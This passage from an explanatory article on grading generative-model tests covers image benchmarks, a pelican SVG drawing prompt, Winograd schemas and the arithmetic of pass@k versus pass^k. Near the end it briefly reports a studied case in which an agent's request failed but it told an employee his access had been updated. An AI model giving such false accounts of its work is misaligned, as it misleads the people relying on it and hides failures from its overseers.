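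But no *GenEval* prompt describes an action, such as riding, throwing or holding, or says what to leave out, and every prompt begins with "a photo of". Templates could include some of what is missing. A prompt like the one about the old man's parents is harder to produce with a template, because its most important condition is unstated.

Templates also have little to do with what people usually want from an image model. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) tries to reduce that gap by taking 2,000 of its 4,000 prompts from requests typed by real users. IMG.LY writes prompts based on the tasks designers do, including one for a sticker with a transparent background. None of the models produced a transparent background, and some painted in the grey-and-white checkerboard that editing programs use to indicate transparency. A template for objects and colours probably wouldn't have revealed this problem.

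Kamath and colleagues kept the templates but made the scenes more complicated. *GenEval 2* has 800 prompts built from 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations, and counts from two to seven. Each prompt has three to ten conditions, with 100 prompts for each number of conditions. One of the longest is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". This is about as odd as the scenes in the bet, but a program can produce hundreds like it. The equal steps in length also let a tester see roughly where a model starts to fail. In a hand-written set, longer prompts usually differ from shorter ones in many other ways, so it's hard to tell whether length caused a failure.

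Kamath and colleagues limit their random combinations by reserving verbs for pairs of animate characters. A prompt may place a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo, but it can't have the bagel chase the flamingo. They wanted to test basic skills rather than the model's ability to imagine a running bagel. A person writing prompts by hand could decide that the running bagel was worth testing.

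### High scores and the old hard prompts

Scores on *GenEval* have risen a great deal since 2023, when the score was 0.61. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) raised one version of the image model Qwen-Image from 0.75 to 0.88 by training it on corrections to its own pictures. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94 overall and a perfect score on prompts with two objects. It uses no further training, but repeatedly refines the result for each prompt, doing more work on difficult ones. The 2023 models had a single try for each picture, so part of the increase from 0.61 to 0.94 comes from a more generous procedure.

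Kamath and colleagues consider *GenEval* saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. When people judged pictures made from the longer prompts, all four recent models in the study scored between 94.8% and 96.7%. *GenEval*'s own program gave the same pictures lower scores, which hid how little room for improvement was left. Researchers still use the benchmark, which at least allows comparison with older papers. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image models, reports *GenEval* results from the original checking program alongside results on *GenEval 2*.

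Newer models also do much better on some of the hand-written prompts from 2022. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's experiment with DALL-E 3, which is itself an old model by now. Agreement was higher for every relation tested, and rose from below 40% to above 80% for "on", "near" and "in".

Text inside generated pictures has improved just as clearly. When Marcus and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a baseball game between Supreme Court justices and the FBI, it added gibberish captions to the pictures. In IMG.LY's test, which ignored capitalization, 13 of the 15 models spelled the made-up brand name "Aurelia" correctly. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model, did worst. Abdoli and colleagues report that all four of their models put the right address on a mailbox that was supposed to look like a car, although two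 of them drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels.

Image models have been slower to improve at counting and positioning objects. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time on *GenEval 2* but put them in the right positions only 60% of the time. Kamath and colleagues found that even the best models of 2025 almost never got everything right on the longest prompts. The further training that raised Qwen-Image's score from 0.75 to 0.88 on the older *GenEval* raised its score on *GenEval 2* only from about 33 to 36 out of 100. So a 2025 model would probably have drawn a pear and a knife correctly but might still have miscounted the seven pieces.

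When a short prompt set becomes saturated, its author can write harder prompts in an afternoon. Doing so breaks the comparison with earlier results, since a lower score may only mean that the new prompts are harder. IMG.LY therefore adds prompts without changing or removing old ones, and labels each published score with the version of the set that produced it.

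## Single prompts and short prompt sets for text models

Text models can also draw if the tester asks for the picture as code. The best-known test of this kind is a single prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison introduced in October 2024. In other short tests, a text model has to finish a story, count the letters in a word or work out what a pronoun refers to. Right and wrong answers are much easier to tell apart in some of these tests than in others.

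### A pelican drawn in code

An SVG file is text that lists shapes such as circles, lines and curves, with their positions and colours, and a web browser turns the list into a picture. A text model can therefore draw by writing SVG, but normally without seeing the result. The pelican's leg has to end at the pedal, and its far leg has to disappear behind the bicycle frame. When Willison gave the prompt to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the summary of the model's reasoning included a check on the length of the pelican's shin.

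Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, chose his prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles were available for models to have seen in training. Marcus and colleagues had the same concern about training data when they searched for pictures matching their captions. Willison ran the prompt through 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In a later talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he added that pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw and that pelicans can't ride bicycles. The model therefore has no usual pose to copy and has to draw a short-legged bird somehow reaching the pedals.

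He also wanted a test he could understand by looking at it. In a 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he counted 30 significant model releases in six months and said he was losing trust in the leaderboards that rank them. His blog now has more than 150 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”.

He usually publishes one drawing per model, or one per reasoning level for the many recent models that let the user choose how much reasoning they write before answering. He doesn't normally send a follow-up prompt, but in April 2026 he did for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model returned a web page with an excellent drawing and an animation that sent the pelican into the top left corner. Willison told it that the pelican had ended up off the screen, and the next version worked. If he scored the test, he would have had to decide whether the first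 reply failed and whether the second one counted.

### A test without a pass rule

The prompt has few conditions. The output must be an SVG, it must show a pelican and a bicycle, and the pelican must be riding the bicycle. Most of what Willison comments on is something else. In August 2026 he praised a drawing by Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from Alibaba that is small enough to run on a laptop. His posts tagged *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* list six things he liked about it:

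1. The bicycle frame is the right shape.
2. There is a leg on each side of the bicycle.
3. The pelican has a clear pouch.
4. The wings reach the handlebars.
5. The lines suggesting motion are behind the bicycle, not in front.
6. The background is tasteful.

Some of these points are defensible as part of the request, since a bicycle with a badly shaped frame is arguably not quite a bicycle and a rider normally has a leg on each side. The motion lines and the background are extras. With reasoning switched off, the same model drew a recognisable pelican on a badly shaped bicycle, with feet that missed the pedals and wings that didn't reach for the handlebars. A lenient grader could pass that drawing because its subject is obvious, but a grader who required every point on Willison's list would fail it.

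His comments on some later drawings show how much depends on the list. Each of these is the drawing he featured for that model.

| Model | Bicycle frame | Legs and feet | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | correct | on either side of the frame, touching the pedals | misshapen helmet |
| Mistral Large 4 | right size | on the pedals, but both pedals are in front of the frame | none mentioned |
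| Kimi K3.1 Pro | good | on the pedals, but both legs are on the same side | none mentioned |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | good | correctly placed | odd fingers, slightly misaligned pouch |

All four probably pass if the grader applies only the words of the prompt. A grader who required a leg on each side of the frame would fail Kimi and perhaps Mistral, and one who required a drawing without obvious faults would fail all four.

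Which bird a drawing shows is less a matter of taste. When Willison tested Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, the model described its own drawing as showing a white goose. This resembles Surge's check on the fox pictures, in which people described what they saw without knowing the prompt. The model's description is weaker evidence, since a model may describe pictures badly, but Willison wasn't impressed by the drawing either.

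Graders can also disagree about format. GLM-5.1 and Kimi 2.6 both put their SVGs inside web pages, and Kimi 2.6 added sliders for speed and wing flapping. Someone who needed a plain SVG file would have to extract it. Willison treated the additions as a bonus, which is reasonable for a blogger who enjoys surprises but would be less reasonable if the output were going to a program that required a particular file format.

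### How the drawings changed

In October 2024, an early drawing by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for the bird's body and a yellow, banana-like beak. By his 2025 talk, Willison thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn a pretty good pelican, although the bicycle looked a little cyberpunk. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro added a fish in the bicycle's basket. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest reasoning level, drew the best pelican he had seen from Anthropic, with a leg on each side, a wing on the handlebars and a blue hat. That drawing took almost 14 minutes and cost $3.30.

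Some of the improvement comes from generating more tokens for each drawing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, drew a round tan bird with a pink beak, and Willison wrote that the model "sucked" at pelicans. A year later its successor, Haiku 5.5, drew a proper pelican with its feet on the pedals. But the older model had no reasoning levels and wrote about 1,500 tokens, while the newer one used about 67,600 for the drawing he featured. The other Haiku 5.5 drawings are probably a better comparison, and he found a good bicycle frame at every reasoning level except the lowest.

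His standards have also risen. A recognisable bird on two wheels was an achievement in 2024, and by late 2026 he was remarking on a single missing bar in the frame. With a fixed pass rule from 2024, the test would probably be saturated by now. Without one, it stays interesting for longer, but his verdicts from different years are hard to compare. He publishes the drawings, so readers can compare those more easily.

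### What the pelican can still tell

In 2025 better models tended to draw better pelicans, which made the joke benchmark useful, but there were already exceptions. Willison thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of the five models that took turns as the supposed best in late 2025, but he says most practitioners preferred Claude Opus 4.5 over the next couple of months. In April 2026 a 20.9 GB Qwen model on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. Hardly anyone would have concluded that the Qwen model was better overall, and Willison took the result to mean that the test was no longer useful as a benchmark.

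In September Willison wrote that comparing companies by their pelicans "may not make much sense now (if it ever did)", but he still finds the test useful for comparing models from the same family, or the same model at different reasoning levels. For example, every drawing by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked better to him than the best one by GPT-5.6 Sol, even at Astra's lowest level, where a drawing cost less than 10 cents. The test also exposed a fault that had little to do with drawing. At its highest level, Claude Opus 5.5 twice used up its limit of 128,000 tokens on reasoning and returned no picture, which is one of the few pelican results that every grader would score the same way. Each failure cost $2.56.

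The narrower use has problems too, because Willison generally shows one drawing per level, so a difference between two neighbouring levels may be luck. In November 2026 he found that drawings by Meta's small model Muse Ember didn't consistently improve with its reasoning level. The drawings were also about as good as those by Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. Extra reasoning and a bigger model may not help much with drawing pelicans, or six single drawings may be too few to show that they do.

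The test can also be too hard for the models being compared. In May 2026 Willison gave the prompt to 21 versions of a small IBM model, compressed by different amounts. He expected the larger versions to produce better drawings. But nearly all the drawings were terrible, so he found no pattern, and the smallest version produced the best bicycle.

When leading models draw good pelicans, a new prompt can reveal differences between them again. A reader suggested a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter, and GLM-5.1 drew a far better one than any other model Willison tried. He has since used an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars, partly because Haiku 5.5's reasoning began by identifying the pelican prompt as a classic test. Recognising a prompt doesn't prove that a model was trained on it. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) looked for signs of such training and found no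 good evidence. Willison praised the study as much more careful than his own "deeply unscientific" benchmark.

### A unicorn in TikZ

The pelican prompt had a well-known predecessor. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing figures in scientific documents. They ran the prompt three times over about a month while OpenAI was developing the model, and the drawings became more sophisticated.

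The unicorn drawings had no written pass rule either. The unicorn had to be recognisable, and readers could see that the later drawings were better. A second task was closer to a proper test. The researchers changed the drawing's code, removed the part that drew the horn, and asked GPT-4 to restore the horn. The model had to work out from the code where the head was. A horn on the unicorn's back would be a clear failure, even to someone who liked the rest of the picture.

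This task also partly addresses the worry about copying. A model might have memorised code for a unicorn, but that wouldn't help it find the head in an altered drawing. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because Microsoft had early access to a version that the public never got. Bubeck later said in a talk that the unicorns got worse when OpenAI trained the model further for safety. So getting a worse unicorn from the public version with the same prompt wouldn't have shown that the paper was wrong. Judging by the pelicans of 2026, leading models can probably draw a recognisable unicorn easily now.

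### Unfinished stories for GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was built to continue a text, so Marcus and Davis tested it with the beginnings of short stories that call for common sense. They described the results in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. In one story, you have poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. In GPT-3's continuation, you drink it and die.

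In another prompt, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but his bathing suit is clean and stylish. GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court. In a third, a table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 suggested removing the door, then described cutting it in half with a table saw.

A continuation succeeded if a sensible person would accept it, which a reader can usually judge in a few seconds. The first story looks like a failure because grape juice isn't poisonous, but the prompt never said that the story had to be realistic. It describes a drink that looks fine and can't be smelled, which reads rather like the start of a murder mystery, where a death would be a good continuation. The lawyer in the bathing suit could come from a comedy. The door answer is debatable even as practical advice, because taking a door off its hinges does widen the opening a little. A lenient grader could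 pass that part of the answer and ignore the part about the saw.

Marcus and Davis expected people to reply that GPT-3 would succeed with another wording, and they gave an example themselves. When they introduced the juice story as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one. They objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. This is a strong argument against relying on the model, but a less persuasive argument that it had no information about grape juice. A single right choice between two options isn't much evidence that it did have such information, since guessing would be right half the time.

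The same dispute arises over repeated attempts. A supporter could rerun the prompt until the drinker survived, or a critic until he died, and either could then publish a real output. Most current models would probably handle these particular stories correctly, since companies train them to follow instructions and not merely to continue a text.

### Counting letters and resolving pronouns

The question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" has a single correct answer, three. In 2024 many people noticed that capable models answered two. The usual explanation is that a model reads tokens, not separate letters. A model that writes out its reasoning can get around this by spelling the word before counting, and a model with software tools can run a short program.

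The strawberry question is now so well known that a right answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters. Asking about a similar word is a better test. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users reported that it sometimes counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. Newer models do better when they reason before answering, but a model that counts correctly in one word may still miscount in another.

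A program can check the answer if it finds the right part of the reply. The r's in "strawberry" are the third, eighth and ninth letters. A program that only searched for the figure 3 would wrongly pass a reply that found r's in positions 3 and 8 and concluded that there were two. The tester can avoid this by asking for only a number. People who ask this question in everyday life are often unsure only about the end of the word, but this is a weak defence of "two" because the prompt asks about the whole word.

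A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made of these pairs. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so the reader needs to know something about how objects fit into containers.

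Good schemas are hard to write. Levesque and colleagues warn against sentences such as one in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant. Pills cannot be pregnant, so a program could answer by associating "women" with "pregnant" and ignoring the rest. They also warn against sentences in which both readings make sense. If Frank is pleased when Bill says that "he" has won, Frank may have won, or he may be happy for Bill. The bet's prompt about the man, the cat and the top hat left room for disputes over the correct reading, which a well-written schema rules out before any model answers.

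The pairs allow stricter scoring, in which a model gets credit only if it answers both sentences correctly. A model that guesses at random gets half the sentences right on average, but only a quarter of the pairs. A model that always chooses the first noun would score 50% on the trophy and suitcase sentences if they were graded separately, and zero if they were graded as a pair.

By 2019 several models answered more than 90% of Winograd schemas correctly, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023). The original puzzles are therefore of little use for comparing current models, though at least one forecasting question about general AI still includes a score on them among its conditions.

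### Which answers leave room for leniency

These tests vary in how much judgment the grader needs. For some, a program can compare the answer with a key, as it can for the word limits in the test by Zhou and colleagues. For others, most readers can check the answer at a glance. Grading takes the most judgment when the quality of an answer is a matter of taste.

| Test | What counts as success | How to check it | What a lenient grader might excuse |
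|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in a word | the right number | program | an unexpected format |
| Winograd schema | the right noun | program | one wrong answer in a pair |
| Horn put back on the unicorn | a horn on the head | a glance | a crooked horn |
| GPT-3 stories | a sensible continuation | a glance, usually | an odd but possible event |
| Unicorn or pelican drawing | no written rule | a glance for the subject, taste for the quality | almost any fault in a recognisable drawing |

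Leniency about an answer's format is fairly harmless, because "three" and "3" mean the same thing. Leniency matters more in the middle of the table, where the grader has to imagine circumstances in which an answer would make sense. Graders who want the model to pass can usually think of some. A tester could limit this by asking a direct question, such as whether the juice is safe to drink, but would then learn less about what the model writes when nobody points out the problem.

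For drawings, the tester could ask only whether there is a pelican, a bicycle and a rider. Most people would then agree on the grades, but the test would no longer distinguish between good models. Asking which of two drawings is better keeps the test useful for longer, but makes the grades depend on taste again. Willison found that Fable 5.1's best pelican had less flair than one by Gemini 3.7 Flash, but pointed out that he had asked for an SVG, not for flair. Someone choosing a picture for a children's book might well prefer the Gemini drawing, and someone testing whether models do only what the prompt says might prefer the plainer one.

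Graders who judge by taste may even prefer an answer that goes well beyond the request. When Willison asked Qwen 3.8 27B for a circle, it reasoned for several minutes and produced an animated design that he called "absolutely beautiful" and "entirely not what I had asked for". A grader who checked only for a circle would probably pass the design, while one who wanted a circle and nothing else would fail it. A grader choosing the nicest picture might rank it first.

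## One success in ten attempts, or success every time

Willison usually shows one pelican per model, while Scott Alexander's bet allowed ten images per prompt and required only one to be right. A stricter bet could have required all ten to be right. The same model can be almost certain to pass Alexander's rule and fail the stricter one.

### The two formulas

Suppose a model succeeds at a prompt with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. Under a best-of-k rule, the model passes the prompt if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the model passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

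Under an every-time rule, the model passes only if all k attempts succeed, which happens with probability p^k. Both formulas give p for one attempt and the following results for ten.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
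| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.35 |

A model that succeeds half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of failing all ten attempts, and the same chance of succeeding in all ten. Requiring one success in ten therefore separates weak models well, but gives nearly the same score to a model that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time. Requiring success every time separates those two easily, but gives all weaker models a score near zero.

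### Three of five prompts, ten images each

The bet added a second step, because the model had to pass three of the five prompts. Assume that it has a 10% chance of success on each image, whatever the prompt. It then passes a prompt with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.651, and fails it with probability 0.349. There are ten ways to choose which three prompts pass, five ways to choose which four pass, and one way for all five to pass:

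- exactly three: 10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² = 0.336
- exactly four: 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 = 0.314
- all five: 0.651⁵ = 0.117

The total is about 0.77, so a model that gets nine out of ten images wrong would probably win the bet. With only one image per prompt, the chance of passing a prompt is 0.1, and the same three lines give 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001. The model's chance of winning is then 0.009, about ninety times lower.

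The rules also differ in how good a model must be to have an even chance of winning. Winning takes a majority, three of the five prompts, so the model needs an even chance of passing each prompt. That requires a success rate per image of 6.7% if one success in ten images is enough, 50% if there is only one image per prompt, and 93% if all ten images must be right.

Nobody reported how many Imagen pictures were generated to support Alexander's claim of victory, and the calculation also shows why that number matters. A model that succeeds on 1% of images has less than a 1% chance of winning with ten images per prompt. If someone generates a hundred per prompt and shows only the best, the chance rises to 74%.

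### Grading mistakes

Now suppose the model can't do any of the prompts, but the grader wrongly passes 5% of its pictures. With ten pictures per prompt, the model passes each prompt with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40. The three lines of the earlier sum become 0.232, 0.078 and 0.010, so the model wins the bet with probability 0.32. With one picture per prompt, it would win about once in 900 tests.

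False fails hardly matter under best-of-k. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the correct pictures from a model with a 10% success rate, the model's chance of passing a prompt falls only from 65% to 63%, because another attempt may succeed. Under the every-time rule, false fails matter more than false passes. With the same grader, a perfect model gets ten passes in a row only 60% of the time and fails the whole test 32% of the time. A tester with limited time should therefore recheck the passes under best-of-k and the fails under the every-time rule.

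Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested programs that language models wrote for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the set's basic tests, then ran a much larger collection of tests to see which of those were wrong. Weaker models had a larger share of these false passes among their accepted programs, and trying again couldn't reduce it. Some of the weaker models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, however many attempts they had. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false passes on expanded versions of that study's two benchmarks and on a third benchmark.

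This is partly because wrongly accepted outputs make up a larger share of the passes when a model rarely succeeds. If a grader passes every right output and 5% of wrong ones, about 95% of the passes are correct for a model that succeeds half the time, but only 17% are for a model that succeeds 1% of the time. A single accepted picture from a model that has failed the same prompt many times is therefore worth checking again.

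Stroebl and colleagues also scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted between 0 and 8 for each false pass. Even when they subtracted nothing for generating programs, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models it was zero, meaning that a user would do better not to use the model. Prompts that need many attempts tend to be hard, and hard prompts produce more false passes.

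### Correlated results and unequal prompts

The 32% chance of a false win assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. But a grader who misunderstands "holding" will probably make the same mistake on all ten pictures of the fox. In an extreme case, the grader accepts everything for 5% of prompts and makes no mistakes on the rest. The average rate of false passes is still 5%, but a hopeless model now passes each prompt with probability 0.05, however many pictures it makes, and wins the bet about once in 900 tests. If instead there is a 5% chance that the grader accepts everything on all five prompts together, the model wins 5% of the time. The average error rate is therefore not enough to calculate the risk of a false win.

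A model's attempts may be correlated too, which makes best-of-k harder to pass and the every-time rule easier. If all ten pictures were copies of the first, the chance of passing would be p under either rule. Marcus and colleagues noticed that DALL-E 2 produced all ten pictures for a caption in a single artistic style, even when the caption didn't specify one. For a prompt about Lincoln and Washington exercising, the pictures all looked like early nineteenth-century cartoons. The attempts may have been correlated, or this caption may nearly always lead to that style, in which case they could still be independent. Running the caption again on another day would help distinguish these explanations.

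Reusing seeds can also link the results of different prompts. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), the seed study mentioned at the start, generated 480 pictures with each seed for prompts that asked for four objects. Some seeds produced the right number more often than others, and this seemed to hold for kinds of object outside the original set too. A tester who uses the same ten seeds for every prompt may therefore have good or bad luck on several prompts at once. In the extreme case where all five prompts pass or fail together, the model with a 10% success rate wins the bet 65% of the time instead of 77% with ten images per prompt, and 10% instead of 0.9% with one image.

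The assumption that all prompts are equally hard was wrong for the bet. Surge passed 11 of DALL-E 3's 50 pictures, or 22%. With a 22% chance on every image, the model would have had a more than 99% chance of winning the bet. It passed only two prompts, because nine of the 11 successes were pictures of the cat, and extra successes on one prompt don't count toward another.

The model could still have been capable of satisfying the three prompts on which it had no successes. If its true success rate had been 5% on each, all thirty pictures would have failed about 21% of the time. A second run might well have produced the one successful picture it needed.

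A test can also be easier to pass when its prompts differ in difficulty, especially under the every-time rule. If a model succeeds on 60% of images for each of five prompts, it has practically no chance of getting ten out of ten on three of them. A model that always succeeds on three prompts and never on the other two has the same average but is certain to pass.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who test code-writing models call the best-of-k measure pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test OpenAI's Codex on HumanEval, a new set of 164 problems. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the model had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to many existing problems were available.

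The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any of them works. This gives only a yes or no for each problem, so luck has a large effect. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem and counted the number that worked, c. They then calculated how often a random selection of k programs from the 200 would include at least one that worked:

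pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the problems

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. Putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a figure on average, because it amounts to drawing from the n programs with replacement, which allows the same failure to be drawn twice.

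Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the every-time counterpart, for tests of AI agents that use software tools. Its estimator is the share of selections that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

Surge's grades for DALL-E 3 illustrate both measures. There are 120 ways to choose three pictures from ten. For the farmer prompt, two pictures passed and eight failed, so 56 of the 120 selections contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 0.53, whereas the simpler formula gives 0.49. For the cat prompt, only one picture failed, and 84 of the 120 selections exclude it, so pass^3 is 0.70.

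| Prompt | Passes in ten | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Farmer | 2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Llama, raven and fox | 0 each | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 2.2 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The cat's score of 1.00 doesn't guarantee that three new pictures would include a good one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between choosing from completed runs and making new, independent attempts. The estimator is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but ten pictures can still give a misleading figure.

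Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard, a hundred attempts would have solved nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues show three example problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. For the hardest of these, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is only about 39%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined the same effect on 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with more attempts, but the average over all problems shrank much more slowly, because the hardest problems made up a growing share of the remaining failures.

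The grading rule can also change which settings are best. For one small Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which helps when only one has to work. Two testers who each choose the best settings for their own rule may therefore test the same model at different settings.

### Two agents with the same average

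In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers, such as returning a water bottle, and a program checks the shop's database afterwards. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so some tasks must have been easy enough for GPT-4o to complete nearly every time.

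Newer models still show large gaps. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 had almost the same success rate on a single attempt, with a difference well within the margin of error.

| Model | One attempt | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never completed | Tasks completed all 20 times |
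|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |

Kimi-K3 is far ahead under best-of-20 but far behind when a model must succeed every time. Astra either passed all 20 attempts or failed all 20 on about three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) also found Astra consistent on one group of analytical tasks, where its pass@3 and pass^3 were equal.

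The pass^20 figures are slightly high because of the formula Li and colleagues used. They chose (c/n)^k partly because the unbiased formula gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it uninformative for difficult tasks. With their formula, a task completed 19 times out of 20 still adds 0.36 of a success. Counting only the tasks completed all 20 times would give Astra 45.6% and Kimi-K3 13.4%. However, they also counted technical errors as failures, which lowers the figures. If 1% of attempts hit such an error, an agent that made no mistakes of its own would complete all 20 attempts only 82% of the time.

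Any such figure needs to include the number of attempts. On *E-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, Kimi-K3 scored 87.6% for pass@3 and 58.8% for pass^3. The tasks were different, and succeeding three times in a row is also much easier than succeeding 20 times in a row.

Both measures depend on what counts as a success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each attempt and counts 0.75 or above as a pass. Raising that threshold to 0.90 noticeably changed the ranking of the models under pass^3. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order.

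### Who picks the best attempt

Marcus and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 on fourteen prompts. It passed five when it needed only one success in ten attempts, and none when it had to succeed every time. They wrote that the proper measure "depends on the intended use of the program". They thought it reasonable to judge DALL-E 2 by the best of ten or even a hundred pictures if a graphic artist will choose among them, but wanted a much higher standard for AI that people must trust in safety-critical applications.

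The case for best-of-k is good when someone is there to choose. An artist could discard nine of DALL-E 2's ten pictures in a few seconds, but has to recognise the right one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as letting an "oracle" that knows the tests pick the best program. With a version of Codex trained further on programming problems, a single attempt solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems, and the oracle's choice from a hundred attempts solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the program that the model gave the highest average probability per token, the figure was only 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts depended on the oracle.

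Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* to using pass@k for agents at all. Brooker explains the measure with a six-sided die. Three rolls give at least one six about 42% of the time, against 17% for one roll, though the die is no better. This is a fair objection to treating a high pass@k as a sign of a dependable agent. It is less persuasive in the case of the artist, who needs only one good result and can see which one it is.

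A customer dealing with an agent, by contrast, may not realize that an attempt has failed. Of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, 81% ended normally after the agent had changed something in a database, so the task could easily have looked finished. In one, an employee asked for wider access to a company system. The agent's request returned an error, but the agent told him it had updated his access, so he would have had no obvious reason to ask again. Repeated attempts could also do damage at a real company, which can't normally reset its database after each one as the researchers did.

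The every-time rule doesn't quite suit that customer either, because someone who makes a single request cares about the chance that it succeeds, and on these tasks that chance was about the same for Astra and Kimi-K3. Consistency matters more to the company that runs the service. If the company learns which kinds of request an agent always handles correctly, it can send the others to a person. It would have more trouble identifying those kinds with Kimi-K3, but a company with a reliable way to check each result might still prefer Kimi-K3 and let it try again.

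Testers who publish the number of successes and attempts for each prompt don't have to choose one grading rule for every reader. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for giving only the single-attempt success rate, too often from one run. Readers can work out the result under either rule from Surge's counts for DALL-E 3, but not from the three winning prompts that Alexander reported for Imagen.

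## Every condition met, or partial credit

A strict grader fails an output if it misses any condition, just as an every-time rule fails a prompt if any attempt is bad. The arithmetic is also the same. If a prompt has m conditions and a model meets each one independently with probability a, it meets all of them with probability a^m. With a = 0.9, that is 0.59 for five conditions and 0.35 for ten, while average partial credit is 0.9 in both cases.

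| Chance of meeting each condition | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

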